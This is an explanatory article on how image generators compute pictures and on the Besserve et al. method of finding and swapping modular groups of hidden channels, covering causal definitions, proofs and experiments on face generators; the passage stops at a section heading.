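# Finding and editing the groups of hidden channels that control one property of a generated image

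## How an image generator computes a picture, and what it means to edit a hidden channel

An image generator is a neural network that turns a random or encoded input into an image. It does this through several layers of intermediate values, which are arranged in parallel grids called channels. Training adjusts all of the network's numbers together until the output resembles a collection of example images, and nobody specifies what each channel should control. Yet in many trained generators, some groups of channels mostly affect one visible property, such as the hair or the eyes of a face. By changing only those channels and running the rest of the computation as usual, researchers can alter that property and see how the network produces it. In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, for example, Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) stretched one such group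 to give generated faces disproportionate eyes.

### From a list of numbers to pixels

An image generator starts from a latent vector, a list of numbers that are usually random. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) describes a generator for pictures of bedrooms whose latent vector has 100 entries. A matrix multiplication turns these entries into a stack of very small grids, and four more layers enlarge the grids until they measure 64 × 64 pixels. Each grid is an activation map, the two-dimensional array of values that one channel outputs for one image. A channel, which some authors call a "unit", is one of the parallel feature detectors in a convolutional layer.

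A convolutional layer computes each new map from all the maps before it. For every incoming channel it holds a kernel, a small window of fixed weights. The window slides across the incoming map, and at each position the layer multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. With V₁ to Vₙ for the incoming maps, k₁ to kₙ for the kernels, ∗ for the sliding operation and b for a constant, the new map is

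X = k₁ ∗ V₁ + k₂ ∗ V₂ + … + kₙ ∗ Vₙ + b.

The layer first inserts zeros between neighbouring values to enlarge the grid. After computing the sum, it applies a simple nonlinear step, which in most layers of Radford's generator replaces every negative value with zero. The last layer has three channels, and their activation maps are the red, green and blue values of the picture. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) studied a face generator whose maps widen from 8 to 64 pixels across its layers while the number of channels shrinks from 64 to 3.

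These sizes suggest that the early layers, those nearest the latent vector, are well suited to controlling where things go, and the late layers to controlling texture and colour. One value in an 8 × 8 map corresponds to an eighth of the picture's width, and later convolutions spread its influence further. A value in the last hidden layer affects only the few pixels under a single kernel.

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) showed this on faces in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their network, StyleGAN, receives a transformed copy of the latent vector at every layer instead of only at the first, so some layers can be given one face's vector and the rest another's. When the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 layers used a second face's vector, the result had that face's pose, general hair style, face shape and eyeglasses. When the 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 layers used it, the result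 had the second face's smaller facial features, and its eyes were open or closed to match. Using it from 64 × 64 upward mainly changed the colour scheme and fine texture.

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, studied a StyleGAN with 14 convolutional layers that generates indoor scenes. They ran existing image classifiers on 500,000 of its pictures and, for each concept, found the direction in the latent space that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. They then moved along that direction at selected layers only and measured how much the classifier's score rose. The first two layers controlled the layout of the room, the next four the objects in it, the next six attributes such as lighting, and the last two the colour scheme. Twenty people who judged the edited pictures largely agreed, with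 95% of their choices placing layout in the first group of layers, 90% placing objects in the second, and 85% placing attributes in the third. Only 75% placed colour in the last group, and the other 25% placed it in the layers just before, so the last two groups are not sharply separated.

This ordering is typical, but a network's design can reverse it. In the generator from *Exploiting Spatial Dimensions of Latent in GAN for Real-time Image Editing* (2021), the 8 × 8 input controls colour and texture, while the inputs at higher resolutions control overall structure. *EigenGAN* (2021) points out that image classifiers also normally have the reverse order, with colour and texture represented near the input and objects in later layers. The same paper calls the generator layers nearest the latent vector "deep", which can cause confusion when comparing studies.

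### Three families of generator

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of an encoder, which maps an image to a range of likely latent vectors, and a decoder, the generator, which maps a latent vector back to an image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that training balances reproducing the original image against keeping the encoder's output close to a simple fixed distribution, often a Gaussian. Because the encoder's output stays close to that distribution, a random vector drawn from it should decode to a sensible picture. VAE images tend to be blurry because, when two different photographs lead to overlapping ranges of latent vectors, the decoder minimizes the usual squared-error penalty by outputting an average of the two. The encoder is useful for editing because it supplies a latent vector for an existing photograph.

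A standard generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs the generator with a discriminator rather than an encoder. The discriminator is a second network that receives real and generated images and estimates which are which. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify images more accurately and the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. GANs can produce sharp, detailed images, but Lai and colleagues call GAN training notoriously unstable.

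A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, forming coarse structure first and fine detail later. To train one, engineers gradually add noise to real images until only noise remains, and fit a network to reverse the process. Generation runs this network many times, so it is slower than a VAE or a GAN, which needs only a single pass. Each channel also produces a new activation map at every step, so it has no single map for a given image.

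Researchers often compare generators, or edited pictures with unedited ones, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. Karras and colleagues reduced it from 8.04 to 4.40 on face photographs by retuning and redesigning an earlier GAN. FID describes a whole set of images, so a low value doesn't guarantee that any single image is good.

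### Overwriting a channel

An intervention overwrites chosen internal values of a network and lets the later layers run as usual. A tiny case shows all the parts. Suppose that two channels, A and B, feed the red value of one pixel through fixed weights:

red = 0.5 × A + 0.25 × B + 0.1.

For some latent vector, A is 0.8 and B is 0.4, so red is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. Overwriting A with 0.2 lowers red to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the pixel darkens. The latent vector, the weights and B are unchanged, so the whole drop of 0.3 is due to A.

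In a real generator, several layers usually lie between the overwritten channel and the pixels, and their nonlinear steps make the effect of the edit depend on the values of other channels. For example, a channel in the next layer might compute A − B − 0.1 and replace negative results with zero. With B at 0.4, lowering A from 0.8 to 0.5 takes this channel from 0.3 to 0, and lowering A further changes nothing. If B were 0.1, the channel would keep responding until A fell to 0.2. Researchers therefore usually repeat an intervention over many latent vectors before they say what a channel does.

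Overwriting A also differs from finding another latent vector for which A is 0.2. Both channels depend on the same latent vector, so a new vector would probably change B too. If A is always twice B in the unmodified network, the pair A = 0.2, B = 0.4 never occurs there. The later layers then receive a combination of values that they never received in training, and the resulting picture may be fine or unusable.

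In an early experiment of this kind, Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 pictures from their bedroom generator. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict, from the channels of the second-highest convolutional layer, whether a location lay on a window. They removed all 200 channels that had a positive weight in the classifier, at every location in the image, and generated new bedrooms. Most of the windows disappeared and other objects took their place, so the remaining channels were enough for the later layers to fill the wall. Because all 200 channels were removed at once, the experiment could not show which of them mattered or what else they contributed to.

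### Two meanings of "counterfactual image"

An intervention produces a counterfactual image. In their 2018 paper, Besserve and colleagues define this, by analogy with the study of cause and effect, as the network's output when we keep the latent vector but replace the rule that computes the chosen internal values. It is the image the network would have produced from the same input had those values been different. Anyone with a copy of the network can compute it exactly.

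The phrase is also used more ambitiously, to mean what the world would have looked like if some cause had been different. If a person had inherited another hair colour, their eyebrows would probably differ too, and perhaps their skin. A generator with edited hair channels may or may not make those other changes. Its output shows how the network responds to the edit, which does not establish what would have happened in the world.

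Better training on more pictures does not close this gap by itself. The 2020 paper by Besserve and colleagues shows that a network's inner steps can be wrong even when the real process has the same two-step form as the network and the network matches the distribution of real images perfectly. Suppose that in the world a cause z sets an intermediate quantity to 2z, and the brightness of an image is three times that quantity. A network trained only on brightness might instead learn an intermediate value of z and multiply it by 6. Both processes give a brightness of 6z for every z, so more data on brightness cannot distinguish them. But if the intermediate quantity is set to 2, the brightness is 6 in the world and 12 in the network.

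The paper's toy model leaves much more freedom than a choice of units, which could explain that case. With two convolutions in a row and no nonlinear step between them, one can insert any invertible kernel after the first convolution, provided that the second one undoes it. The final images stay the same, but the intermediate maps and the results of editing them can be entirely different. Real image generators have more layers, and there is no reason to think that photographs come from a process structured like a VAE, so the favourable assumptions fail too.

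### Why look inside the network at all

Editing the latent vector would be simpler than editing the hidden layers, and it sometimes works. Radford and colleagues, for example, turned a generated face by moving its latent vector along a straight line. Much research has tried to make such control systematic through statistical disentanglement, where the entries of the latent vector should be statistically independent and each should represent one property of the image. This approach has two difficulties.

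Real properties are often correlated. Besserve and colleagues give the example of skin colour and hair colour. If independent latent entries controlled the two, the generator would produce every combination, in proportions that no collection of photographs contains. Karras and colleagues consider training photographs that include no men with long hair. If one latent entry controlled masculinity and an independent one controlled hair length, the generator would still produce the missing combination. To fit the photographs, the generator has to learn a curved mapping from latent vector to image, in which no vector produces that combination. Changing one entry then no longer changes just one property. StyleGAN reduces the problem by first passing the random vector through an eight-layer network, whose output, unlike the random vector, need not follow a fixed distribution.

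Independence also fails to single out one representation. Take two independent Gaussian entries, z₁ for hair length and z₂ for face width, and replace them with

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new entries are again independent Gaussians. A generator that computes z₁ and z₂ from u₁ and u₂ and then proceeds as before will produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, but changing u₁ alone now alters both the hair and the face. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent entries with a probability density, Gaussian or not. A method that uses only the images therefore cannot determine which version it has found.

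Despite the theorem, the design of a network or the structure of a data set may happen to favour the readable version. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true properties.

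Hidden channels can be edited separately even if they are not statistically independent. The channels that draw hair and those that draw skin all depend on the same latent vector, so their values may rise and fall together over thousands of generated faces. An intervention can still overwrite the hair channels and leave the skin channels unchanged. Whether the later layers then produce a valid face depends on which group of channels was overwritten. Besserve and colleagues call a group a module if overwriting it still produces a valid face, at least approximately.

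## When a group of channels counts as a module

When a group of channels is overwritten, Besserve and colleagues (2018) count the resulting image as valid if the unmodified network could produce it from some latent vector, whether or not it looks convincing to a person. This standard lets them define a module exactly, in terms of the combinations of hidden values that the network can produce.

### The generator as a causal model

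A structural causal model is a list of variables with a fixed rule for computing each one from others. Researchers usually write such models to describe the world and have to infer the rules from data. In a trained generator, the rules are the operations of its layers, so anyone who has the weights knows them. The latent entries are the inputs, set from outside the model, the image is the output, and the internal variables are computed in between. Each internal variable is typically the whole activation map of one channel.

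Cutting the network at a hidden layer splits it into two functions. The early part turns a latent vector z into a state v, the list of all activation maps in that layer. The late part turns v into an image y:

v = early(z), y = late(v), and so g(z) = late(early(z)).

The early part of the network never produces most conceivable states. Let S be the set of states it can reach, and Y the set of images the whole network can produce. If the latent vector has 100 numbers, Y has at most 100 dimensions, while the space of all 64 × 64 colour images has 12,288.

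Write g_h(z) for the network's output when an intervention gives a group E of channels a new rule h, in the simplest case a constant. To describe the edit as an operation on images, Besserve and colleagues define the counterfactual mapping

C(y) = g_h(g⁻¹(y)).

To apply the mapping, we find the latent vector that produces the image, then run the network again with group E overwritten. The mapping is faithful if it turns every image in Y into an image in Y. For example, lengthening the hair is a faithful edit if, for every face, some latent vector produces the long-haired version without editing.

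### Extrinsic and intrinsic disentanglement

Let T be a transformation of images, such as lengthening the hair, that never leads out of Y. It is extrinsically disentangled if changing a single latent entry has the same effect. In symbols,

T(g(z)) = g(T′(z)),

where T′ changes one entry of z and leaves the others alone. It is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E if changing only the channels in E has the same effect, so that for every reachable state v

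T(late(v)) = late(T′(v)),

where T′ now changes only the part of v that belongs to E.

The latent entries are independent, so only the intrinsic definition allows correlated properties such as hair and skin colour, even though neither definition is stated in terms of probability.

Proposition 1 of the paper is that a counterfactual mapping is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to the group it overwrites. The mapping recovers v from the image, overwrites the channels in E, and then applies the late part. Overwriting the channels in E changes nothing outside E, so the equation for intrinsic disentanglement holds automatically. The only other requirement is that the result stay in Y, which is faithfulness. This half of the proposition follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't help anyone find a faithful edit.

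### Which values can occur together

The definition of a module is more useful for that purpose. Write S_E for the settings that group E can reach, and S_R for those that the remaining channels can reach. The group is modular when the reachable states are the Cartesian product of the two:

S = S_E × S_R.

Every setting of E that occurs must then occur in combination with every setting of the other channels that occurs. The condition is symmetric, so if E is a module, the rest of the layer is one too.

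Suppose that a layer's two channels output single numbers V₁ and V₂, and that z₁ and z₂ each range from 0 to 1. If V₁ = z₁ and V₂ = z₂, the reachable states fill a square, and each channel is a module. If instead V₂ = z₁ + z₂, then V₁ still ranges from 0 to 1 and V₂ ranges from 0 to 2, but the pair (0, 1.5) never occurs. V₁ = 0 requires z₁ = 0, and V₂ = 1.5 would then require z₂ = 1.5, which is above its maximum of 1.

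An ordinary swap can produce this pair. The latent vector (0.8, 0.7) gives the state (0.8, 1.5), and (0, 0.3) gives (0, 0.3). Replacing the 0.8 in the first state with the 0 from the second produces (0, 1.5). Each number is normal for its channel, but no latent vector produces both together. If z₁ and z₂ are uniformly random, and V₁ comes from one run and V₂ from another, a third of the resulting states are unreachable. Besserve and colleagues call this kind of swap between two images hybridization.

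By Proposition 2, any transformation of a module that stays within the module's own range is disentangled. Suppose (a, b) is a reachable state, with a for the module and b for the rest, and a is changed to another reachable setting a′. Because S contains every combination of reachable settings, (a′, b) is also reachable. Some latent vector therefore produces it, and the late part turns it into an image in Y.

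Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved a converse at the level of states. If every swap of coordinates between reachable states leads to a reachable state, the set of reachable states must be a Cartesian product. Their simplest counterexample is a disc. If its radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every point produced by such swaps.

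In the causal literature, "modularity" usually means something weaker. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), it means that intervening on one variable changes how that variable arises but leaves the mechanisms of the others unchanged. Any neural network satisfies this trivially, since overwriting a channel changes no weights. In the example with V₂ = z₁ + z₂, the swap fails even though the two rules are separate.

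### Correlated channels can still be modules

The other half of Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition. An edit is faithful if the new values stay within the group's own range and no latent entry feeds into both the group and the other channels (they have no common latent ancestors). One can then reach any combination (a′, b) by taking the latent entries that feed the group from a run that gave a′ and the rest from a run that gave b. This mixture is a valid latent vector because the latent entries vary freely.

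This condition is stricter than necessary, and it gives up much of what the framework was meant to gain. Groups with no common latent ancestor are statistically independent, because the latent entries are. The interesting modules are those that share latent entries and can still reach every combination of values. For example, if V₁ = z₁ and V₂ = z₂^(1 + z₁), then V₂ goes from 0 to 1 as z₂ does, whatever the value of z₁, so each channel is a module. The channels are still dependent, because the median of V₂ falls from 0.5 when V₁ is 0 to 0.25 when V₁ is 1.

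*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) uses the same condition for latent factors under the name "factorized support". The condition is weaker than independence, so hair and skin colour can satisfy it even if they are strongly correlated, provided that every combination occurs at least occasionally. If a generator exactly reproduces a set of photographs with no long-haired men, that combination never occurs, so hair length and masculinity cannot belong to separate exact modules.

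*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proves that the condition holds for properties that do not cause one another, even when they have a common cause, as long as that cause does not rule out any of their values. Nothing guarantees this last requirement inside a generator, where the shared latent entries are a common cause and can rule values out. For example, if V₂ = z₁ + z₂, setting z₁ to 0 excludes every V₂ above 1.

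### Can a network be run backwards?

The counterfactual mapping contains g⁻¹, so it requires a generator that never gives the same image for two different latent vectors. Suppose the brightness of a one-pixel image is A + B, with negative results replaced by zero. The settings A = −0.5, B = 0.2 and A = −0.9, B = 0.2 both give black. If B changes to 0.7, the first gives a brightness of 0.2 and the second still gives black. The black image therefore has two different counterfactuals, so the mapping is undefined.

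When different inputs to a layer produce the same output, the usual cause is the ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a ReLU layer can keep all its possible inputs distinct only if it has at least twice as many outputs as inputs. Many generator layers double the width and height of the grid and halve the number of channels, which gives exactly twice as many values. At that minimum, the weights must also come in pairs, one a negative multiple of the other, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would arrange them that way. With random Gaussian weights, the layer needs between 3.4 and 10.5 times as many outputs as inputs. A layer with a "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of erasing them, needs only a weight matrix of full rank.

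These results do not show that a given face generator fails. A hidden layer receives only the inputs that earlier layers can produce, and it may map those to different outputs even if it would map some other inputs to the same output. Besserve and colleagues assume that it keeps the inputs it receives distinct. Their argument that the inverse is continuous also requires the latent entries to have bounded ranges. VAEs usually have Gaussian entries, which are unbounded, so Besserve and colleagues propose restricting these entries to a large box that contains most of the probability.

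In practice, an experimenter who starts from a known latent vector doesn't need the generator to be invertible, because they never have to compute g⁻¹ and the edited image is well defined even if the mapping is not. Editing an existing photograph is harder because its latent vector must first be recovered. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) shows that this is NP-hard in general for a ReLU generator, though under mild assumptions it takes only polynomial time with high probability. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), which also defines independence through mechanisms rather than distributions, extends its results on recovering the separate factors to non-invertible generators.

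### Why modularity is only approximate

Shared ancestors are a more serious problem because the initial matrix multiplication in an ordinary generator connects every latent entry to every channel. The sufficient condition in Proposition 1 therefore almost never applies. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the reachable states are probably a strict subset of the Cartesian product.

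Counting dimensions suggests how small that subset may be. Suppose the latent vector has 100 entries and the hair channels, which hold hundreds or thousands of values, determine all 100. Then each setting of the hair channels occurs with only one setting of the other channels. If the other channels also determine the latent vector, the Cartesian product has 200 dimensions, but the reachable set has only 100. Almost every swap between two faces then produces a state that the network never reaches by itself.

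So if swaps work in real networks, it must be because the channels are approximately modular. The hair channels might respond strongly to some directions in the latent space and only faintly to the rest. A swapped state would then lie close to a reachable one. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, Besserve and colleagues report modularity only "to a certain degree".

An ordinary-looking result does not prove that the edited channels are a module, because the late part of the network can also produce such an image from an unreachable state. Let V₁ and V₂ both equal a single latent entry z between 0 and 1, and let the image be one pixel with brightness (V₁ + V₂)/2. The two values are always equal, so neither channel is a module. If z is 0.2, changing V₁ to 0.6 gives the unreachable state (0.6, 0.2), but the brightness is 0.4, the same as z = 0.4 would give. The edit is faithful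 for every starting image.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless impossible states, such as those with an unusual part that later layers cancel out, from "pernicious" ones, which activate parts of the network that are inactive in normal operation. The two are hard to tell apart. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted normally inactive pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. On a task about pronouns, two standard measures of distance from normal states did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, which tended to lie closer to normal states than the others. The pathways were artificial, and in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units leaving their normal range. These rates can't be assumed to hold for image generators,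 but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a small distance from normal states as evidence that an edit used the network's normal mechanism.

### Groups of neurons instead of single ones

An example from Grant and colleagues shows how editing too small a unit can mislead. A layer has four values, and the network's decision depends on the sign of

score = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

In normal operation h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel, and the score is the average of h₃ and h₄. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1, and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) scores −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which scores −1. This makes h₂ appear responsible for the difference between the two inputs, although it normally has no effect. Copying h₁ and h₂ together gives (3, 3, 1, 1), and the score stays at 1.

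Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks. Besserve and colleagues consider a weaker condition, in which several neurons rise and fall together, and argue that a single neuron may then be the wrong unit. Changing one of these neurons alone produces a combination that the network never uses, so it may be meaningless to ask what that neuron represents. The group as a whole may still vary independently of the other neurons. They call this the "mesoscopic" level, between the single neuron and the entire layer, and suggest that the same may apply to brains. In their framework, a disentangled representation also requires deciding which variables belong together, whereas earlier work had assumed that each latent variable could be a module by itself.

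Enlarging the group does not always improve it, however. An entire layer trivially satisfies the definition because there are no other channels left to combine it with, but overwriting the whole layer just replaces one image with another, so the useful modules are small. The definition does not include a procedure for finding them, and there are far too many reachable states to list. Besserve and colleagues therefore group channels by their influence maps, which record the pixels that each channel affects.

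### Faithful edits produce nothing new

By definition, a faithful edit produces an image that the unmodified generator could have produced from another latent vector. It can therefore give finer control over the generator but cannot extend its range. Yet Besserve and colleagues open their paper hoping to generate objects against backgrounds with which they were never associated, such as an elephant in a china shop. If the generator's range matches its training photographs, which is the goal of training, such a picture requires an unfaithful edit.

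They recognise that unfaithful edits can have two very different results. A large value in one channel may saturate the channels after it and leave an artefact, or the edit may successfully extrapolate to something absent from the data. Faithfulness does not distinguish between these cases, because both images lie outside Y. In their 2020 paper on extrapolation, Besserve and colleagues compared an edit of the network with the corresponding change in the real process that produces the data. This standard allows results outside Y.

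New combinations work for a clear reason in at least one kind of network, the additive decoder, which computes a separate picture from each block of latent entries and adds the pictures up. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) describes training one on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half. The decoder could still draw them there together, while a non-additive decoder could not. Each block had already taken all the values it needed during training, and adding the pictures did not depend on which values had occurred together. New combinations are not guaranteed to work in an ordinary generator, because nonlinear steps follow the edited layer.

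## Grouping channels by the pixels they affect

To find the modules, Besserve and colleagues measure which pixels change when they overwrite each channel, then group the channels that affect the same part of the picture. They start from single channels because 64 channels can form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ groups, too many to test. The procedure needs no labels or further training.

### Swapping channels between two images

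An arbitrary constant would be a poor choice for a channel's new values, because the channel may never output anything like it. In hybridization the new values come from a second image. The experimenter draws two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂, runs the network on each, and records the activation maps of one layer. The late part of the network then runs once more. This time the chosen group E has its maps from the second run, and the remaining channels R keep theirs from the first:

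hybrid(z₁, z₂) = late(v_E(z₂), v_R(z₁)).

If E contains the hair channels and is approximately a module, the result is the first face with the second face's hair. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) apply the same swap to single neurons and call it activation patching, the usual name in language model research.

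To find out where a group acts, Besserve and colleagues average the change over many random pairs. The value of the influence map at pixel p is

influence_E(p) = average over z₁ and z₂ of |hybrid(z₁, z₂)(p) − g(z₁)(p)|,

where g(z₁) is the unedited first image. The absolute value prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If a swap brightens a pixel by 0.3 for one pair and darkens it by 0.3 for another, the plain average is 0, but the average absolute change is 0.3.

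A channel has a fixed place in the picture because the photographs are aligned, even though a convolutional layer applies the same kernels at every position. In aligned portraits the hair is always near the top, so a channel that draws strands of hair varies there and is nearly constant elsewhere. A swap changes a pixel only if the channel's values nearby differ between the two images. A channel that drew identical nostrils on every face would therefore have an empty influence map, even though removing it might erase the nostrils.

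Each of these first maps records the response to swapping a single channel, and such a swap may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. This is probably a smaller problem for the map than for a claim about what the channel represents, because a channel in a late layer can only affect pixels close to the position of the change, whatever values it receives.

### From maps to groups

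Besserve and colleagues first smooth each channel's influence map by averaging over a small rectangular window, so that two hair channels that affect neighbouring strands get similar maps. They then set the pixels above the map's 75th percentile to 1 and the rest to 0. In a 64 × 64 image, about 1,024 of the 4,096 pixels are set to 1.

The threshold is relative to each map, so the binary map doesn't show how strong or how concentrated a channel's effect is. A channel that barely changes the picture has as many marked pixels as one that changes it greatly. The eyes occupy much less than a quarter of a portrait, so the binary map of a channel that affected only the eyes would include other pixels too.

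The binary maps become the rows of a matrix S, with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates S by a product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

S ≈ W × H.

With 64 channels, 4,096 pixels and three groups, H has three rows of 4,096 values. Each row is a template, viewable as a picture. W has 64 rows of three weights, which give the amount of each template in each channel's map. Because the weights and templates cannot be negative, the method builds every map only by adding templates together. Besserve and colleagues chose this method because it had already worked well for separating images into meaningful parts. Each channel joins the group whose template has the largest weight in its map.

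Take an image of four pixels and the templates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). (The maps in this example cover more than a quarter of the image, to keep it small.) Suppose a channel has the map (0, 1, 1, 1). The first template covers two pixels, of which the map contains one, so the weight with the smallest squared error is 1/2. The map contains both pixels of the second template, which gets a weight of 1. The approximation is

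0.5 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1),

and the channel joins the second group. Its effect on the second pixel plays no further part, although a swap of the second group will also change that pixel.

Comparing weights only makes sense if the templates have a common scale, because multiplying a template by a quarter and its weights by four leaves the product W × H unchanged. If the first template were (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0), the same channel would have weights of 2 and 1 and would join the first group.

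A more standard method, k-means clustering, represents each group by the average of its maps. Suppose three channels have the maps (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Factorization reproduces all three exactly from two templates, since the third map is the sum of the other two. With two groups, k-means has to group the third map with one of the others. If it is grouped with the first, their average is (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Channels that affect several regions therefore blur the k-means averages, but don't necessarily blur the templates.

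Neither method uses information about how a channel changes the pixels it affects. If one channel controls the colour of the eyes and another controls how far they are open, their influence maps may be identical, in which case no clustering of the maps can separate them. Channels that control the same property may also end up in different groups if the property affects several places. For example, a smile changes the mouth and the cheeks, and lighting changes the whole face. Grouping channels this way is best suited to aligned portraits in which each property of interest has its own region.

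Roy and colleagues use a measure based on the property instead of the image location. They change one known factor of the input, such as an object's shape, record how every neuron responds, and compare the responses to different factors. The less these responses correlate, the higher the network's "circuit modularity". This method could separate eye colour from eye opening, but it needs pairs of images that differ in exactly one of the two. Such pairs are easy to produce for computer-drawn shapes but hard to find among photographs of faces.

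### What Proposition 3 guarantees

Besserve and colleagues prove that the factorization finds the right groups in a toy network with one hidden layer. Each of the network's K latent entries is uniformly random and feeds its own group of n hidden values, with n at least 2. To compute a group's values, the network multiplies the latent entry by n random weights and applies a strictly increasing function, such as a leaky ReLU. The image has more than nK pixels, and each pixel is a sum of hidden values with random weights. Group k affects only the pixels in a region I_k. Regions may overlap, but each must contain at least one pixel that no other group affects.

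According to Proposition 3, each group is then a module with probability 1. Also with probability 1, non-negative factorization of the binary influence maps has a unique solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the templates, and this solution identifies the groups.

The first part follows from the sufficient condition in Proposition 1, because no latent entry feeds two groups. For the second, take two groups of two hidden values each and an image of five pixels. Let the first group affect pixels 1 to 3 and the second pixels 3 to 5. A random weight is almost never exactly zero, so swapping either value in the first group changes all three of its pixels. The four influence maps are

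(1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1).

Two templates reproduce them exactly, and a known theorem on factorization excludes any other pair.

Requiring a private pixel excludes many realistic cases. Suppose one group affects only the eyes and another affects the whole face, including the eyes. If the image has three pixels and the first two show the eyes, the maps are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). These maps can serve as the templates, but so can (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which add up to the second map. With the second choice, the whole-face group has equal weights on both templates, so it cannot be assigned by largest weight. Besserve and colleagues motivate the requirement with an object in front of a background, where only the background appears at the border of the image and only the object appears at the centre.

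Factorization is also barely necessary in the toy network. All channels in a group have identical maps, and different groups have different maps, so sorting the maps into identical sets would be enough to find the groups. Factorization becomes useful when the maps are noisy and overlap irregularly, but the proposition does not cover that case. It also does not cover a real generator, where every latent entry usually feeds every channel, several nonlinear layers follow the edit, and the threshold is the 75th percentile rather than zero.

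Newer theorems relax the condition on overlap, though for a different problem. *Mechanistic Independence* proves that one can recover latent factors that act on separate sets of pixels, even if the factors are statistically dependent. Another theorem allows the sets to overlap as long as neither contains the other, which again excludes the eyes and the whole face. This theorem also requires the learned decoder to satisfy the same condition, and its factors to affect no more pixels in total than the true factors do. Ordinary image-generator training enforces neither requirement.

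### Three groups in a face generator

The first experiment used a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight on the penalty that keeps the encoder's output close to a Gaussian. Besserve and colleagues trained it on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, and swapped channels in an intermediate convolutional layer. When they divided the channels into three groups, one template covered the background, one the face and one the hair. Some individual maps covered more than one of these areas.

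The researchers had to choose the number of groups by hand, so they tested whether their choice gave stable results. They divided the influence maps at random into three equal sets, clustered the first and second together, then clustered the second and third together. Because the numbering of groups is arbitrary, they matched the group numbers from the two runs as well as possible before comparing the labels in the second set. With three groups, more than 90% of the shared maps got the same label both times. The templates from the two runs were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical. Consistency dropped considerably with four groups, and k-means did worse than the factorization.

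This is good evidence that the three groups do not depend on a lucky selection of channels, but weaker evidence that three is the right number. Consistency would be 100% with a single group. After the best matching, even two unrelated groupings agree on at least a third of the maps if there are three groups and at least a quarter if there are four, so some drop in consistency from three to four is expected. A grouping can also be stable because the method makes the same mistake every time.

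The researchers made hybrids by passing two pictures through the encoder and swapping one group of channels at a time between the resulting images. Swapping the face group put the second person's facial features under the first person's hair without a visible seam. Copying a patch of pixels would often leave a seam, but here the later layers compute the whole picture from the mixed channels, so they can adjust the boundary between face and hair.

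The mixed channels may still be in a state the network cannot normally reach. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention in language models and found that all three moved the internal values away from their normal distribution, even when the model behaved as intended. They add that this alone does not make the conclusions of such experiments wrong. For the β-VAE, the hybrids show only that the later layers tolerate these combinations.

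Besserve and colleagues repeated the experiment with DCGAN, the type of network that Radford and colleagues had used for bedrooms. Three groups again gave the most stable templates, but the groups were harder to name. One covered the eyes, mouth and top of the head, another the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the image, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, so a grouping can be stable and produce decent pictures without matching the parts that a person would distinguish.

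This result is also encouraging, because DCGAN's channels could be swapped in groups even though nothing in its training promotes the separation of properties in the latent vector. The hidden groups in the β-VAE may therefore not be just a by-product of the research it comes from, which does seek such separation. In their paper on extrapolation, Besserve and colleagues reused the method to find the hair channels of a VAE.

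### Editing two layers at once

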